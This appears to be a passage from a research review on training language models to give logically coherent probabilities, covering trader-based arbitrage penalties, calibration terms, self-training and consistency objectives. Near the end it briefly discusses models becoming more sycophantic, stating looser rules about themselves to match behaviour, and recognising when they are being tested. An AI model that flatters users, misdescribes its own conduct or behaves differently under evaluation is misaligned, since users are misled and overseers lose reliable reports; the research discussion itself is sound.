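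Dragonevskiy had predicted this kind of failure and added a calibration term to prevent it, which penalized the model by its Brier score on claims with a known answer. In a second experiment with ten runs, eight met the stability standard set in advance, and one of the other two missed it very narrowly. Average accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, slightly above the control group's 83.2%.

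A later experiment left out the trader but kept the calibration term to find out which was responsible. The table shows the guaranteed profit per ticket.

| Training | Negation, median | Between formats, mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term explains part of the improvement on negation, because it also taught the model the right answers for the negated claims. It did not reduce the differences between formats, so the trader must have caused the improvement there. The figures also show that teaching a model facts without attention to consistency can make it less coherent.

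The method partly carried over to other models. With Phi-3.5-mini, it halved the profit between formats, and factual accuracy was higher than in the control group. With Qwen2.5-7B, it removed almost all of the median profit on negation and nearly halved the profit between formats, but one of four runs collapsed. Four more runs used a weaker trader or a stronger calibration term, and none collapsed, which suggests that the balance between the terms needs adjusting for each model.

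Dragonevskiy wrote these trades by hand. In another experiment, a small network chose among eight possible trades, four of which were worthless because they paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received only the prices and surface features, such as the words the two claims shared. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the genuine trades, and training against this network worked about as well as training against the exact opponent. This result matters because nobody can list in advance all the logical connections in ordinary text.

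### Coherence through extreme confidence

Before any training, Dragonevskiy set a rule to abandon the project if every model's median profit across several kinds of logical relation was below 0.05, because there would then be too little incoherence to be worth removing. All four models met this condition, with medians from 0.000 to 0.024. Dragonevskiy accepted the result but found large violations of particular relations that the medians did not reflect.

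A model can easily satisfy most of the relations behind those medians by giving extreme answers. Suppose it assigns probability 0 to every claim. Its answers to two paraphrases are then equal, its probability for "A and B" is no higher than its probability for A, and its probability for "a is higher than c" is no lower than the minimum its premises allow, which is 0. It fails only the negation check, because its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 0 instead of 1.

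Dragonevskiy later measured how far each model's answers were from 0.5, on a scale from 0 (an answer of exactly 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). Qwen2.5-7B was close to 1 on nearly everything, including questions about invented people and objects, which it could only guess at. The 1.5B model was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Part of the larger model's apparent coherence therefore came from overconfidence. Training does not inevitably cause this overconfidence, since SmolLM3-3B was confident about real facts and much less so about invented ones.

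Some of the measured incoherence came from an error in reading the model's answers. In an early run, one of the Cyrillic letters that stood for an answer was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Dragonevskiy discarded that run. Penalising the model for this incoherence would have trained it to fit the faulty readout.

### Finding the logical connections

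Penalizing incoherence requires knowing which answers constrain each other. Andrews proposes building the questions so that these connections are known from the start, for example by dividing tomorrow's weather into possible outcomes and asking about combinations of them. The penalty is then the arbitrage profit from the linear program described earlier. A model cannot reduce that profit to zero by satisfying only some of the relations, as it could with a list of separate checks. Andrews also suggests using a second model to search for questions on which the first does badly.

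Andrews proposes this without experiments and stresses that coherent beliefs can still be terrible. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs are an example of this in practice. Although coherence can be measured without labels, the training that worked reliably used labels.

Another approach is to let the model find the connections itself. Betz and Richardson tested this in their artificial language. Each model started from sentences to which it gave high probability, generated texts that continued them, and trained on the sentences from those texts that it rated most probable. Over 300 such steps, the models violated the multiplication rule less, and the order of earlier sentences affected their answers less. The simulated authors wrote no new texts for this stage, but Betz and Richardson mixed in four sentences from the original texts for every ten the model generated. Those sentences may have helped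 keep the models from drifting, as the calibration term did for Dragonevskiy.

*Deductive Closure Training* does something similar in English. It starts from seed documents, which can be trusted facts, new information from a user or text the model has written. The model then generates statements that follow from each document or contradict it, along with questions and answers. In one example, the model starts from the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom and derives that the UK is famous for country music. The choice of seeds matters as much as the inferences, because the method spreads the consequences of false statements as well as it does those of true ones.

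Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that all of these methods have the same form. Ordinary training judges one answer at a time, while many faults appear only when someone compares several. They propose scoring groups of answers with a consistency function, which is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not, and adding its average to the usual objective:

usual objective + λ · (average consistency score).

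The number λ determines how much consistency counts. The same formula covers logical relations, paraphrases and sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. Another language model can do the scoring, since recognising a contradiction is usually easier than avoiding one. This makes the method much more widely applicable than Andrews's, but less exact. For example, a judge that compares answers two at a time would miss the incoherence in the race with seven horses.

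Pres and colleagues expect that a model trained only for consistency might avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, so they recommend keeping the usual training objective as well. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can make a sycophantic model more sycophantic. This is possible because a consistency score doesn't depend on which of two conflicting answers the model keeps. If a model gives one user the correct answer and another user a flattering one, changing either answer can make the two agree.

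The same ambiguity affects training for introspection. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of itself correctly predicts its behaviour. If a model states a rule that implies it will refuse a request, but then complies, training can teach it either to refuse or to state a looser rule. Either change makes its description accurate, but the model refuses the request after the first and still complies after the second.

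Researchers also disagree about whether more coherence would make models safer. Goldstein suggests that people could use the cycles in a rogue AI system's preferences to take away its resources. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that strong pressure towards consistency might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested. They still expect a model that describes itself reliably to be easier to oversee.

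### Consistent belief or consistent wording

A model could learn that the probability it gives to "it is not the case that p" should be one minus the probability it gives to p, and so become coherent on negation without assessing any claim differently. Any coherent believer must follow a rule like this, so learning it is not in itself a trick. It is unclear whether the model would learn a general connection between claims or only a habit tied to certain phrases.

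Dragonevskiy tested this with a Russian phrase for "it is false that", which had not appeared in training. For Phi-3.5-mini, the profit on negation was 0.0052 with the new phrase, compared with 0.126 for the control group, so the model had learned much more than a response to one phrase. But the profit with the familiar phrase was only 0.0000076, which means that part of what the model had learned depended on the wording.

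The results for other logical relations were mixed. Training on negations and formats also made Qwen2.5-1.5B more coherent on transitivity, which the trader had never tested. The trader's average profit fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, while factual training alone raised it to 0.020. This went against Dragonevskiy's prediction that coherence would not spread to relations involving more claims. In the first experiment, the model was no more coherent on conjunctions after training than before, although it did not get worse as the control group did. Pres and colleagues hope that training on some relations will teach consistency in general, as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others, but so far the evidence for this is modest.

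All of Dragonevskiy's figures are first-token probabilities, so they don't show whether the training also changed the numbers the model would state or the bets it would choose. If a belief is something that guides decisions, a change in one readout is only a small part of the evidence needed to show that the model's beliefs changed.

New information is a harder test, because a model that has only matched its phrases would not be expected to revise related claims correctly. Betz and Richardson trained their models on a sentence that contradicted something all the simulated authors had agreed on. Models trained on this sentence alone came to believe it but became badly incoherent. Models that also kept training on their own texts came to believe it too, but they stayed about as coherent as before and adjusted other beliefs roughly in the direction that their earlier conditional probabilities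 required. Betz and Richardson call them "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

This is better evidence of connected beliefs than agreement between two phrasings, but it comes from small models and a language that can express only the order of items. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a chat model trained against a trader. They could teach it a new fact, ask about consequences several steps away, in wording the trader never used, and compare its first-token probabilities, stated numbers and bets. If the model had learned only consistent wording, its probabilities for the familiar phrases should change, while its bets and its probabilities for the more distant consequences should stay mostly the same.
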